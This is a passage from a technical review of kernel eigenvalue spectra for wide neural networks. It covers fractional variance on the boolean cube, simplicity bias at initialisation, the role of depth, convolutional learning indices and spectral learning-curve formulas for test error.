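Yang and Salman proposed that, to learn a target of degree k, one should choose a network whose kernel has a large fractional variance in that degree, and they tested this by training networks. The measure makes sense for comparing two networks on the same target, because N_k is then the same for both. It is less suitable for comparing two degrees within one network. In the example, degrees 0 and 1 have almost equal fractional variances, but the constant mode has an eigenvalue three times as large as each linear mode. The degree 1 total is high only because it covers three modes, and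 a learner has to find the coefficient of each.

### The same spectrum on the cube, the sphere and Gaussian data

Few datasets consist of random bits, so results that held only on the cube would be of limited use. Yang and Salman proved that, in high dimensions, their results also hold for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and for inputs whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. For all three distributions, as d grows with the degree k fixed, the degree-k eigenvalue multiplied by d^k approaches Φ^(k)(0), the kth derivative of Φ at zero overlap. About d^k/k! modes share the degree-k eigenvalue. Gaussian inputs also differ in length, so the derivative in their case is the one for inputs of typical length.

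The three distributions agree because two random inputs in high dimension are nearly at right angles. Their overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 0.09 for d = 128, so only the shape of Φ near zero matters. Gaussian inputs vary in length, but in high dimension nearly all have a length close to √d.

Multiplying the limiting eigenvalue by the number of modes gives a simple formula for the fractional variance of degree k in high dimension:

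(Φ^(k)(0)/k!) / Φ(1).

The numerator is the coefficient of c^k in the Taylor series of Φ. For Φ(c) = exp(c), the limits for degrees 0 to 3 are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%. The exact values on the 128-bit cube are 36.9%, 36.9%, 18.3% and 6.0%, so the limit is already a good approximation at that size.

The cube is also much easier to compute with than the other two distributions. On the sphere, each eigenvalue is an integral of Φ against a polynomial that oscillates rapidly in high dimension and grows very large near the ends of the range. On the cube, each eigenvalue is a weighted sum of d + 1 values of Φ. Many of the weights are negative, so adding the terms directly causes large rounding errors. Yang and Salman avoided this by taking differences between neighbouring values of Φ k times and then averaging the results, none of which is negative. They also compared the three spectra numerically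 for a kernel with a smooth, S-shaped activation function. By d = 128, the eigenvalues up to degree 5 were very close for all three distributions.

However, all three distributions vary equally in every direction, unlike the distribution of photographs, so the theorem does not give the modes for real images. Researchers later approached this problem with Hermite polynomials.

### A few exact eigenvalues instead of a decay rate

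Earlier analyses mostly focused on how fast the eigenvalues fall as the degree or frequency goes to infinity. This makes sense on a circle, where each frequency has only two waves and a small dataset can contain enough information to learn high frequencies. But in high dimensions, the number of modes grows so quickly with degree that no dataset is large enough to learn modes beyond the low degrees.

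Yang and Salman argue that a table of similarities among n examples has only n eigenvalues, which approximate the n largest eigenvalues of the kernel. On the 128-bit cube, degrees 0 to 5 contain 275,584,033 modes, so it takes at least that many examples to detect the eigenvalue for degree 6. By comparison, ImageNet has about 15 million images, each with far more than 128 dimensions. Yang and Salman repeated the count for MNIST, assuming images of 24 by 24 pixels, and got 523 billion modes. MNIST images are actually 28 by 28, which raises the count to about 2.5 trillion and strengthens the argument.

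On this view, two kernels with the same decay rate at high degree can still behave quite differently on any real dataset, because their behaviour there depends on the first few eigenvalues. This is what "fine-grained" means in the title of their paper. Decay rates also don't show most of the effects they were interested in, such as how the share of degree 3 changes between a 2-layer and a 10-layer network.

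Yang and Salman conclude that the small eigenvalues "cannot affect the machine learning process very much". This is right for each one separately, but together they can have a noticeable effect. The high-degree part of the kernel is close to zero for any two different examples and positive when an example is compared with itself. It therefore adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the table K_n, just as a ridge does. With Φ(c) = exp(c) in high dimension, the degrees above 2 hold 8% of the sum of all eigenvalues, so learning from a dataset just large enough to learn degree 2 is like learning with a ridge of that size.

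### Do random networks favour simple functions?

Yang and Salman first used their eigenvalues to examine a well-known explanation of why neural networks generalise, from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Valle Pérez and his colleagues had studied a small network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output bit, which can represent nearly all of the 2^128 functions from 7 bits to 1 bit. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often the network computed each function.

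A few functions came up repeatedly. The frequencies closely followed a law in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, and extending this law to all 2^128 functions implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were also simple, which Valle Pérez and colleagues measured by estimating how far the string of a function's 128 outputs could be compressed. Changing the distribution of the random weights had very little effect. They argued that, among the functions that fit the data, training finds each one roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce it. They called this bias the "fundamental source of regularization" in deep networks.

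Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with 10,000 random networks for each of several settings. With ReLU units they found the same bias, and one function accounted for more than 10% of the sample. They then replaced ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, like tanh. As they increased the variance of the random weights, σ_w², repeated functions became rarer. At σ_w² = 4, no function appeared more than once.

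Valle Pérez and colleagues had encoded input bits as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. This has the same effect as adding a bias to the input and shrinking the first layer's weights, so it should favour simple functions somewhat more. Yang and Salman also ran their experiment on 0/1 inputs and got similar results.

### How the spectrum explains the difference

On the 7-bit cube, the CK has eight distinct eigenvalues. For the ReLU network with weight and bias variances (σ_w² and σ_b²) both equal to 2, constant functions account for more than 80% of the variance. The output of such a network barely changes from one input to another, and changes even less often after rounding to a single bit.

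The fractional variance of degree 0 is the average correlation between the network's outputs at two randomly chosen inputs. If two inputs differ in half their bits, their overlap is 0. The first layer adds the same random bias to both, which raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so both inputs produce values with a positive average, and the correlation rises to 0.74 after the next set of weights and biases. It is 0.83 at the output. Even two opposite inputs end up with a correlation of 0.73.

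The exact shares on the 7-bit cube are about 84% for constant functions, 13% for linear functions and 3% for everything else. Repeated sampling of one function mainly reflects the constant share. But a classifier's target is usually far from constant, so how the remaining 16% is divided matters more for learning. About four fifths of it goes to linear functions, so this network does have a strong bias towards low degrees.

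Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a related result without using kernels. If a single unit has random weights, no bias term and n input bits with values 0 and 1, the number of inputs for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1. With 7 bits, the function that is always 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 if all functions were equally likely. They also proved that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the bias towards nearly constant functions, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

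The erf network behaves differently because erf is an odd function. Without bias terms, flipping every input bit flips the sign of the output, so all the eigenvalues for even degrees are zero, including the one for constants. When σ_w² is small, most of the variance is in degree 1, but it is spread over seven linear modes. Rounding a random combination of these modes to a single bit can give about 15 million different functions, so a sample of 10,000 may contain few repeats even if nearly every function in it is close to linear. The eigenvalues can distinguish this network from one with no simplicity bias, but counting repeats cannot.

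An erf network with 32 layers and σ_w² = 4 comes close to having no bias. Its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, so its output is white noise on the odd functions, and every odd function from 7 bits to 1 bit is equally likely. There are 2^64 of these functions, so the chance of any repeat among 10,000 samples is about one in 370 billion.

In this network, each layer makes different inputs less alike. Two inputs that differ in one of seven bits start with an overlap of 0.71, but after 32 layers their correlation is only about 0.004. Kernel regression with this CK can therefore learn almost nothing from an example except the output at that input and at its exact opposite. The network can represent every odd function, but its kernel provides no basis for choosing among those that fit the data.

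### The ordering that every network keeps

One general form of simplicity bias does survive. Yang and Salman proved that for the CK or NTK of any fully connected network on the cube,

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ ….

The proof uses the fact that Φ has a Taylor series with no negative coefficients, so it is enough to check each power of c separately. On three bits, for example,

c² = 1/3 + (2/9)(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3),

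where x_i now stands for +1 if the two inputs agree on bit i and −1 if they differ. This gives μ_0 = 1/3 and μ_2 = 2/9. In the same way, c³ gives μ_1 = 7/27 and μ_3 = 6/27. A sum of such powers with non-negative coefficients has the same ordering.

No choice of depth, activation function or starting weights can therefore give a product of five bits a larger eigenvalue than a product of three. These choices affect only how steeply the eigenvalues fall within the even degrees and within the odd degrees, and how the two groups compare. Yang and Salman call the result a weak simplicity bias because the theorem allows eigenvalues to be equal, as they are for all the odd degrees in the 32-layer erf network. The theorem also applies to single eigenvalues rather than fractional variances, which can increase with degree because there are more products to add up.

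### Does the bias at the start affect generalisation?

The spectrum of an untrained network is relevant to the claim about alignment only if changing it changes how well the trained network generalises. Valle Pérez and colleagues could not easily test this because their ReLU network kept its bias whatever the distribution of its weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used Yang and Salman's finding that S-shaped activations allow the bias to vary. They raised σ_w from 1 to 8 in networks with 10 layers of tanh units on 7 bits, and the preference for compressible functions weakened, as expected.

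They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted all 64, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The pattern was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where test error increased with both σ_w and depth.

They estimated that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too weak, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the complex functions together had more probability than the simple ones. A bias towards simple functions therefore does not explain good generalisation unless it is strong enough. Mingard and colleagues describe the σ_w = 8 network as "artefactual", so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for a problem that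 practitioners often face.

The experiment supports the claim about alignment only indirectly, because it measures compressibility instead of eigenvalues, and the two can disagree. For example, parity has a very short description but the highest possible degree. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in their inputs. These functions are simple by several measures, but the paper notes that not every simple function is likely to arise. Sensitivity is closer than compressibility to what the eigenvalues measure, because it is polynomially related to degree, as *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) points out.

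*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) extends the question to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights always has some input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Such a transformer therefore has zero probability of computing parity or FIRST, which returns the first bit and so has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere. In a fully connected network, by contrast, no odd-degree function has a larger eigenvalue than FIRST, which has degree 1. The theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, but in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

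## Fractional variance tested on trained networks (2019–2020)

Yang and Salman's spectra describe kernels, but the claim about alignment concerns trained networks. To connect the two, Yang and Salman trained many networks on targets of known degree and checked whether a larger fractional variance in that degree was associated with a lower loss.

### From a random function to a prediction

Their reasoning starts with the random functions that untrained wide networks compute. Some of these functions agree with the training examples. If gradient descent trains only the last layer and runs to convergence, the function it finds, averaged over random starting weights, is the mean of those that agree. The kernel thus acts as a prior, a guess about the target made before seeing any data. The more the target looks like a typical draw from this prior, the better the network should generalise.

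The same statement holds with the NTK when all layers are trained. In that case the prior is only a calculation tool, because the functions of untrained networks follow the CK's distribution, not the NTK's.

The squared coefficients of a draw equal the eigenvalues λ_i on average, so Yang and Salman proposed comparing the λ_i with the target's v_i². In their tests, all of the target's power lay in one degree k, and they used the fractional variance of that degree instead.

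### Polynomials of known degree

The main test used strings of 128 random bits as inputs. Each target was a sum of ten randomly chosen products of k bits, with random coefficients scaled to give a total power of 1, and k ranged from 0 to 3. The networks had ReLU units, a width of 1,000 and between 0 and 10 hidden layers. Yang and Salman trained either the last layer or all layers, with ten random seeds for each combination.

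Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 1,000 examples, so a network saw up to 100 million different inputs. Every 1,000 steps, the loss was measured on 10,000 new inputs, and the lowest of the 100 results was kept.

The loss was generally lower where the fractional variance was higher, as expected. But the relation between the two was not clean. It changed with the degree of the target and with whether only the last layer or all layers were trained, so a given fractional variance does not correspond to any particular loss.

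### Which depth suits which degree

Yang and Salman calculated fractional variances for networks with 1 to 128 hidden layers, ReLU or erf units, and a range of starting variances. The depth that gave a degree its largest fractional variance increased with the degree. For erf networks, this was true of odd and even degrees taken separately, and the effect was much stronger than for ReLU networks.

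The high-dimensional formula for fractional variance explains this. For ReLU networks without biases, it gives these shares, with the CK first and the NTK second.

| Hidden layers | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% / 15.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 15.9% / 23.9% | 0% / 0% | 2.3% / 10.2% |
| 2 | 49.4% / 22.9% | 30.2% / 31.9% | 13.8% / 20.5% | 2.9% / 6.1% | 3.8% / 18.6% |
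| 3 | 60.5% / 26.5% | 20.0% / 22.8% | 10.8% / 16.6% | 3.6% / 7.5% | 5.1% / 26.5% |
| 5 | 73.6% / 29.9% | 10.5% / 13.9% | 6.7% / 11.4% | 3.1% / 7.0% | 6.2% / 37.8% |
| 10 | 87.2% / 31.6% | 3.4% / 6.6% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 1.5% / 4.4% | 5.4% / 51.4% |

With one hidden layer, the fractional variance of degree 3 is zero. A second layer applies the same nonlinear function again, which produces the missing c³ term, and the fractional variance of degree 3 peaks at three layers. For degree 2, it is highest with one layer.

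Each layer added beyond the peak harms the two kernels in different ways. ReLU layers make any two inputs look more alike, so the CK approaches a constant. In the NTK, the fractional variance lost by low degrees goes mostly to high degrees. In the limit of infinite depth, the NTK's similarity between any two different inputs is a quarter of an input's similarity to itself. A predictor using this kernel can fit the training examples but gives the same output for every new input. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) shows that the predictor remains useful if depth and stopping time scale suitably with the size of the dataset.

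To test the effect of depth on trained networks, Yang and Salman used the same polynomial targets, trained only the last layer, and ran 100 seeds per setting. The depth with the lowest loss increased with the polynomial's degree. This also held for inputs drawn from a sphere or a normal distribution. They left out degrees above 3 because the loss was high at every depth.

The limited width of these networks weakens the result. When only the last layer is trained, a network of width 1,000 has 1,001 adjustable weights, but there are 8,128 modes of degree 2 and 341,376 of degree 3. Averaged over random targets, even the best weights capture at most about 12% of the power of a degree-2 target, or 0.3% of a degree-3 target. Networks of every depth therefore fail almost completely in the degree-3 comparison. The spectrum describes an infinitely wide network, which does not have this limit.

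Yang and Salman also trained ReLU networks with 0 to 10 hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded each network's best test error. On both datasets, the best depth was one hidden layer when only the last layer was trained and about five when all layers were. Error rose steadily at shallower and deeper settings. The networks matched the best published accuracy for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and came within a percentage point of it on MNIST.

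This is good evidence that fully connected networks can be too deep for real tasks, but not for fractional variance in particular, because nobody knows what degree a CIFAR-10 label has. Yang and Salman therefore tested only whether a best depth exists, not whether the spectrum predicts it.

### Training all layers, or only the last

In the table, degree 3 has about twice the share under the NTK that it has under the CK, and constants have a much smaller share. Yang and Salman also found, across activation functions and starting variances, that the NTK had the larger share more often at higher degrees. This may be because the NTK's recursion multiplies the previous layer's NTK by another function of the overlap c at each layer, and multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees.

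Training only the last layer is predicted to work better for simple targets, and training every layer is predicted to work better for complex ones. The test used targets of degree 0 to 6, one to five hidden layers, both activation functions, three learning rates and a range of starting variances. The listed settings make 3,150 combinations, each run with one seed. Training the last layer alone was meaningfully better only when the target was a constant.

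This result roughly matches what the spectra imply for ReLU networks, but not for erf networks. For erf networks, the CK sometimes has the larger fractional variance in degrees above 0, so last-layer training should sometimes have performed better on those targets, but it never did. Yang and Salman report this discrepancy but don't explain it.

The number of trained weights may partly explain the ReLU result. At width 1,000, training all layers of a network with two hidden layers adjusts more than a million weights, while training only the last layer adjusts 1,001. For any degree above 1, this is a large advantage unrelated to the spectrum. The fully trained networks may also have changed their kernels during training. Either effect would favour training all layers even if fractional variance had no influence, so the ReLU result supports the prediction less strongly than the agreement suggests.

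### The largest stable learning rate

The spectrum also gives a prediction about training itself, because the step size has to stay below 1/λ_1 for gradient descent to converge. On the boolean cube, the ordering theorem means that the largest eigenvalue is either μ_0 or μ_1, so the limit is 1/max(μ_0, μ_1). (The paper's main text at one point gives the limit as max(μ_0, μ_1), where it means the inverse.)

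In high dimension, μ_0 is about Φ(0) and μ_1 is about Φ′(0)/d, which is much smaller. As long as Φ(0) is not zero, the largest stable learning rate should therefore be about 1/Φ(0).

Yang and Salman compared the predicted maximum learning rate with the real limit for networks of 1 to 16 hidden layers. For each network, they ran a binary search between zero and 16 times the predicted rate, training for 1,000 steps at each candidate rate to see whether the loss diverged. They did this for random bits, the sphere, normally distributed inputs, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

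When only the last layer was trained, the prediction was highly accurate on all five, including photographs. When all layers were trained, it was usually too low, especially for deep networks. A larger step can move the weights so far that the fixed kernel no longer describes training, without making the loss diverge. Yang and Salman suggest half the predicted rate as a safe choice.

Fractional variance is computed for random bits, and how accurate its predictions are for photographs depends on how the images are prepared. Yang and Salman subtracted the average image from each image and scaled the results to equal length. This centring brings the average overlap between images close to zero, as it is for random bits. With other kinds of preparation the prediction was less accurate, and it failed for ReLU networks on two compressed versions of CIFAR-10.

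This prediction comes closer to the measured values than any other in the paper. But it depends only on the largest eigenvalue, not on the target, so it supports the kernel description of training but provides little evidence about whether alignment predicts generalisation.

### What fractional variance leaves out

Yang and Salman called fractional variance "clearly just a rough indicator" and hoped that later work would replace it. Some of its failures follow from the equation for gradient descent.

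In the main polynomial test, the learning rate was half the theoretical maximum. For a fixed kernel whose largest eigenvalue is μ_0, the fraction of squared error that remains after t steps is then

(1 − μ_k/μ_0)^(2t).

How fast a network learns a target depends on the eigenvalue of a single mode rather than the total for its degree. In the NTK of a network with three hidden layers, the share in degree 2 is about twice the share in degree 3 (16.6% against 7.5%), but the degree-3 share is divided among 42 times as many modes. After 100,000 steps, less than a millionth of the error on a degree-2 target should remain, against about 85% of the error on a degree-3 target. It is therefore unsurprising that the relation between fractional variance and loss changed with the degree.

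The measure does not include the number of training examples. That number did not matter in the polynomial tests, because every batch was new and the total of 100 million examples was nearly 300 times the number of degree-3 modes. The tests therefore show spectral bias in training time, but they do not show which network would learn a target from fewer examples, which is what the alignment claim concerns. With 10,000 examples, a kernel method of this kind could not learn a general degree-3 target at any depth, however large the share of degree 3.

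Fractional variance also can't determine which depth is better for a target that mixes degrees. For example, the majority vote of three of the 128 bits has three quarters of its power in degree 1 and one quarter in degree 3. Going from one hidden layer to three raises the share of the NTK's variance in degree 3 from zero to 7.5%, but lowers the share in degree 1 from 50% to 22.8%.

The rest of the spectrum also affects how well a kernel learns. With one hidden layer, the NTK has 23.9% of its variance in degree 2, against 15.9% for the CK, which favours the NTK for a degree-2 target. The NTK also has 10.2% in higher degrees, against 2.3% for the CK. On a dataset just large enough to learn degree 2, that higher-degree part acts as a ridge, which slows learning from clean labels but can help when labels are noisy. The better kernel may therefore depend on the noise, which was absent from the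 polynomial tests. Later formulas for test error combine the eigenvalues, target power, number of examples and noise in one calculation.

### Does depth matter to a kernel at all?

A year later, *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) reported a result that seems to contradict the findings on depth. For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2) for the CK and k^(−d) for the NTK as the degree k goes to infinity. These rates are the same at every depth, apart from the zero eigenvalues of bias-free networks with one hidden layer.

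The proof uses the kernel's behaviour where two inputs almost coincide. Because ReLU has a kink at zero, the kernel contains fractional powers of t = 1 − c near t = 0. The CK has a term proportional to t^(3/2), and the NTK has one proportional to t^(1/2). A smooth kernel would have only whole powers of t, and its eigenvalues would fall faster than any power of k. The smallest fractional power sets the rate of decay. Adding a ReLU layer changes the coefficient of that term but not its power.

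If the eigenvalues of two kernels fall at the same rate, the same functions have a finite complexity penalty under both. In this sense, a deep ReLU kernel can represent only the functions that a shallow one can. Bietti and Bach concluded that kernels are an unsatisfactory way to understand what depth does for fully connected networks.

The two results are compatible because Bietti and Bach let the degree grow in a fixed dimension, while Yang and Salman consider small degrees in a high dimension. In the table above, the CK's share of degree 2 falls from 15.9% with one hidden layer to 2.5% with ten, while the rate of decay at high degree stays the same.

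In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues computed NTK eigenvalues for networks of different depths, with inputs on a circle and on an ordinary sphere. At high frequencies, the eigenvalue curves for all depths became parallel. At low frequencies, the curves for deeper networks were flatter, which implies that deep networks, unlike shallow ones, learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

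Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, wrote the NTK as a sum of powers of the overlap c, whose coefficients give the fractional variances in high dimension. With one hidden layer, the powers up to c³ hold 93% of the total for ReLU activations and 97% for tanh. The coefficients eventually fall as a power of the degree for ReLU but exponentially for tanh, so here too one could not predict from the decay rates that the two kernels are so similar at low degrees, where most of their weight lies.

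It is less clear how much the difference at low degrees matters in practice. Bietti and Bach ran kernel ridge regression on 50,000 MNIST digits with kernels of one to four hidden layers, choosing the ridge on held-out data. Accuracy stayed between 98.60% and 98.67% for the CK and between 98.46% and 98.53% for the NTK. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, each kernel's accuracy varied by no more than 0.15 percentage points across depths. If depth changes the kernel's low-degree eigenvalues, tuning the ridge seems to compensate for most of the effect on these datasets.

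This casts some doubt on the spectral explanation of Yang and Salman's result on MNIST, where fully trained networks did best with about five hidden layers. If the NTK's accuracy hardly depends on depth, networks of intermediate depth may do better because of something the initial kernel does not describe, such as feature learning or the behaviour of gradient descent at finite width. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

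### Convolutional networks, where degree is not enough

Bietti and Bach limited their conclusion to fully connected networks. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, so the eigenvalue of a product of inputs depends on where those inputs are in the image. Xiao (2022), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, worked out this dependence for very wide networks in high dimension.

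He finds that the eigenvalue of a mode is about d^(−ℒ), where ℒ is what he calls the learning index. Learning the mode takes somewhat more than d^ℒ examples, or that many training steps if data are unlimited. In a fully connected network, ℒ is the mode's degree. In a convolutional network, it is the sum of a frequency part, which counts the factors in the product, and a spatial part, which measures how far apart they are.

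Xiao's main example has d = 256 inputs and four convolutional layers, each applied to non-overlapping groups of four. The layers reduce the inputs to 64 units, then 16, then 4, then 1. Each factor in a product adds ¼ to the frequency part, because a group of four has d^(1/4) members. The spatial part is ¼ times the number of links in the smallest tree that joins the relevant first-layer units to the final unit.

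A function of degree 5 whose inputs all lie in one group needs a tree of three links, so ℒ = 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. A product of two inputs at opposite ends of the image needs two separate branches with six links in all, so ℒ = 2/4 + 6/4 = 2. These two functions should be about equally hard for the network to learn.

| Target | Fully connected | Two layers, groups of 16 | Four layers, groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
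| Two neighbouring inputs, degree 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Two distant inputs, degree 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbouring inputs, degree 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Fractional variance by degree would be misleading for such a kernel, because modes of the same degree can have very different eigenvalues. The table also shows how much the disputed choice of depth can matter. In a fully connected network, the eigenvalue of degree k is about Φ^(k)(0)/d^k, and depth can change only the numerator, so choosing the right depth reduces the number of examples needed by only a constant factor. In a convolutional network, using more layers with smaller filters can lower the exponent of d.

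Xiao tested this with 327,680 examples, or about d^2.28, on a target that combined functions with various indices. As predicted, fully connected networks learned only the parts of degree 1 and 2, and adding layers hardly helped. NTK regression for the four-layer convolutional network removed more than half of the error on the local degree-5 function, and an ordinary finite-width network learned it almost completely. The theory was less accurate about the order of learning, since the trained network learned the local degree-5 function before the distant product, while the kernel learned them in the opposite order. Xiao suspects this difference comes from an effect of stochastic gradient descent that the kernel does not capture.

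Xiao assumes in his theory that the patches of an image are independent. This is false for photographs, but one of the theory's predictions was still correct for them. Many convolutional networks end with pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. He predicts that pooling reduces the number of examples a network needs but not the number of training steps when data are plentiful. He trained ResNet50 on ImageNet with and without its pooling layer. With an eighth of the images, accuracy was 57.7% with pooling and 38.4% without. With all 1.28 million images, it was 76.5% with pooling and 74.5% without.

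## A formula for test error from the spectrum and the target (2020–2023)

In 2020, several groups derived a formula for test error that includes the number of examples, the noise and the rest of the spectrum, all of which fractional variance leaves out. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived it for noise-free labels in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, and Canatar and colleagues extended it to noisy ones. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) reached the same result by a different method in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*. Simon and colleagues later simplified the formula and its derivation, and they credit Sollich's 2001 paper with the first version.

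### The formula

The formula applies to kernel ridge regression with n examples and ridge δ. Each label is the target's value plus random noise with variance σ². The effective regularisation κ is the positive solution of

n = λ_1/(λ_1 + κ) + λ_2/(λ_2 + κ) + … + δ/κ.

The right-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so there is exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly. More examples lower κ, and a larger ridge raises it.

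The learnability of mode i is its term in this sum:

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

If the target has coefficient v_i along mode i, the learned function's coefficient, averaged over possible training sets, is L_i v_i. Modes with λ_i well above κ are almost fully learned, modes with λ_i = κ are half learned, and modes with λ_i well below κ are mostly missed.

The average learned function therefore lacks a part (1 − L_i)v_i of each mode. An individual training set adds errors of its own, and one multiplier accounts for all of them. This is the overfitting coefficient,

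E_0 = n / (n − (L_1² + L_2² + …)).

The test error is then

E_0 × ((1 − L_1)²v_1² + (1 − L_2)²v_2² + … + σ²).

This test error includes the noise in the test labels, so the error relative to the true function is lower by σ². If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the test error is E_0. E_0 is always above 1, because predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1 and fitting the noise makes the predictions worse.

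### Three bits, four examples

In the three-bit example with the kernel exp(c), setting n = 4 with no noise or ridge gives κ = 0.215 and E_0 = 2.43.

| Degree | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Test error for a target of this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.178 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 1.74 |

All these targets have a total power of 1, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. For the majority function, the error is ¾ × 0.32 + ¼ × 1.74, or about 0.67. For parity, aliasing raises the error above 1.

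These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because the theory assumes many examples and many modes. Averaging over all 70 ways to choose four different inputs gives the exact errors, which are 0.28 for a single bit, 0.62 for majority and 1.64 for parity. The formula is much less accurate on the example with two inputs and one training point. It gives the contrast target an error of 494% of its power, but the correct figure is 193%.

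### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the target is the mode φ_i itself and the ridge is zero. Kernel regression can fit the labels with φ_i, or it can combine other modes into a function that takes the same values at the training points. It chooses the mixture with the smallest complexity penalty. If a is the share it gives to φ_i, the penalty is

a²/λ_i + (1 − a)²/κ_i,

where 1/κ_i is the penalty of the cheapest imitation of φ_i by other modes. The minimum is at a = λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i). This is exact for any training set on which the other modes can imitate φ_i, and it has the same form as the learnability. Simon and colleagues get the same expression from matrix algebra.

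The exact κ_i depends on the mode and the training set. They argue that with many modes, adding or removing one barely changes κ_i, so a single κ can replace all the κ_i. They also expect κ to vary little between large training sets.

They find κ from a conservation law. For a given training set, the learnability of mode i is λ_iφᵀK_n⁻¹φ, where φ lists the mode's values at the training points. The matrices λ_iφφᵀ for all the modes add up to K_n, so the learnabilities add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of K_n⁻¹K_n, which is n. This gives the equation for κ when δ = 0. Differentiating κ with respect to the eigenvalues shows how much the learned coefficients vary between training sets, which leads to E_0. They treat the ridge as a tiny equal increase in every eigenvalue, and the noise as target power in a mode with eigenvalue zero.

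The derivation replaces the modes' values at the training points with independent draws from a normal distribution, a step that nobody has justified in general. The real values are not independent. On the cube, for example, x_1 and x_2 determine x_1x_2.

The other derivations make similar replacements. Jacot and colleagues state their replacement as an assumption, then prove bounds on the remaining error. The bounds tighten as n grows, but they need a positive ridge and become useless as δ approaches zero, the case that corresponds to training a wide network to convergence. Bordelon and colleagues use two approximations, one that tracks how the solution changes as examples are added one at a time, and the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Both give the same formula. The main reason to trust the formula is that it matches experiments, including tests on real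 images, although the Gaussian assumption fails for some low-dimensional data.

### A fixed budget of learnability

The conservation law holds without the Gaussian assumption. When the ridge δ is zero, the learnabilities of a kernel's modes sum to exactly n. The sum is the same for any complete set of orthogonal functions, and it is less than n when the ridge is positive. In the three-bit example, there are four examples and eight functions, so every kernel that can fit the data has an average learnability of one half.

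Therefore, no kernel can learn every function well. The older "no free lunch" theorem also implies this, but it averages over all possible targets, most of which look like random labels. Simon and colleagues average only over a basis, so their result also limits how well a kernel can learn the functions people care about.

They also prove that raising one eigenvalue never lowers that mode's learnability and never raises any other mode's. The regression relies more on a mode with a larger eigenvalue, both when that mode is the target and when it only matches the target on the training data. In the three-bit example, raising the eigenvalue of parity from 0.039 to 0.379, the same as for single bits, lowers the predicted error for parity from 1.74 to 0.41 but raises the predicted error for a single bit from 0.32 to 0.41.

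Each new training example raises a mode's learnability L_i in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i). Modes that are about half learned therefore gain the most, and modes with eigenvalues far above or below κ gain little.

For parity on many bits, the budget gives a lower bound on the error. Take an odd number of bits d and a fully connected network. Yang and Salman's ordering theorem implies that parity has the smallest eigenvalue of all the products of an odd number of bits, or ties for it. There are 2^(d−1) such products and n units of learnability, so parity can have a learnability of at most n/2^(d−1). Simon and colleagues conclude that its test error is at least

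(1 − n/2^(d−1))².

With 31 bits, getting the error below one quarter takes at least 537 million examples. This holds for any depth, activation function or starting weights, as long as the network behaves like its kernel. The same argument works for an even number of bits. For the 10-bit parity function that Xu and colleagues used, it gives a minimum error of 37% of the target's power with 200 examples.

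### Cumulative power

To compare whole targets, Canatar and colleagues defined the cumulative power distribution. C(i) is the share of the target's power that lies in the first i modes:

C(i) = (v_1² + … + v_i²) / (v_1² + v_2² + …).

They use this curve as their measure of task-model alignment. If two targets share the same kernel and data distribution, the labels have no noise, and one target's curve is higher at every i, the formula implies that this target has the lower test error, as a fraction of its power, for every n. This is because the error is an average of the factors E_0(1 − L_i)², weighted by the target's power in each mode. These factors get larger as the eigenvalues get smaller, so moving power to an earlier mode cannot raise the average.

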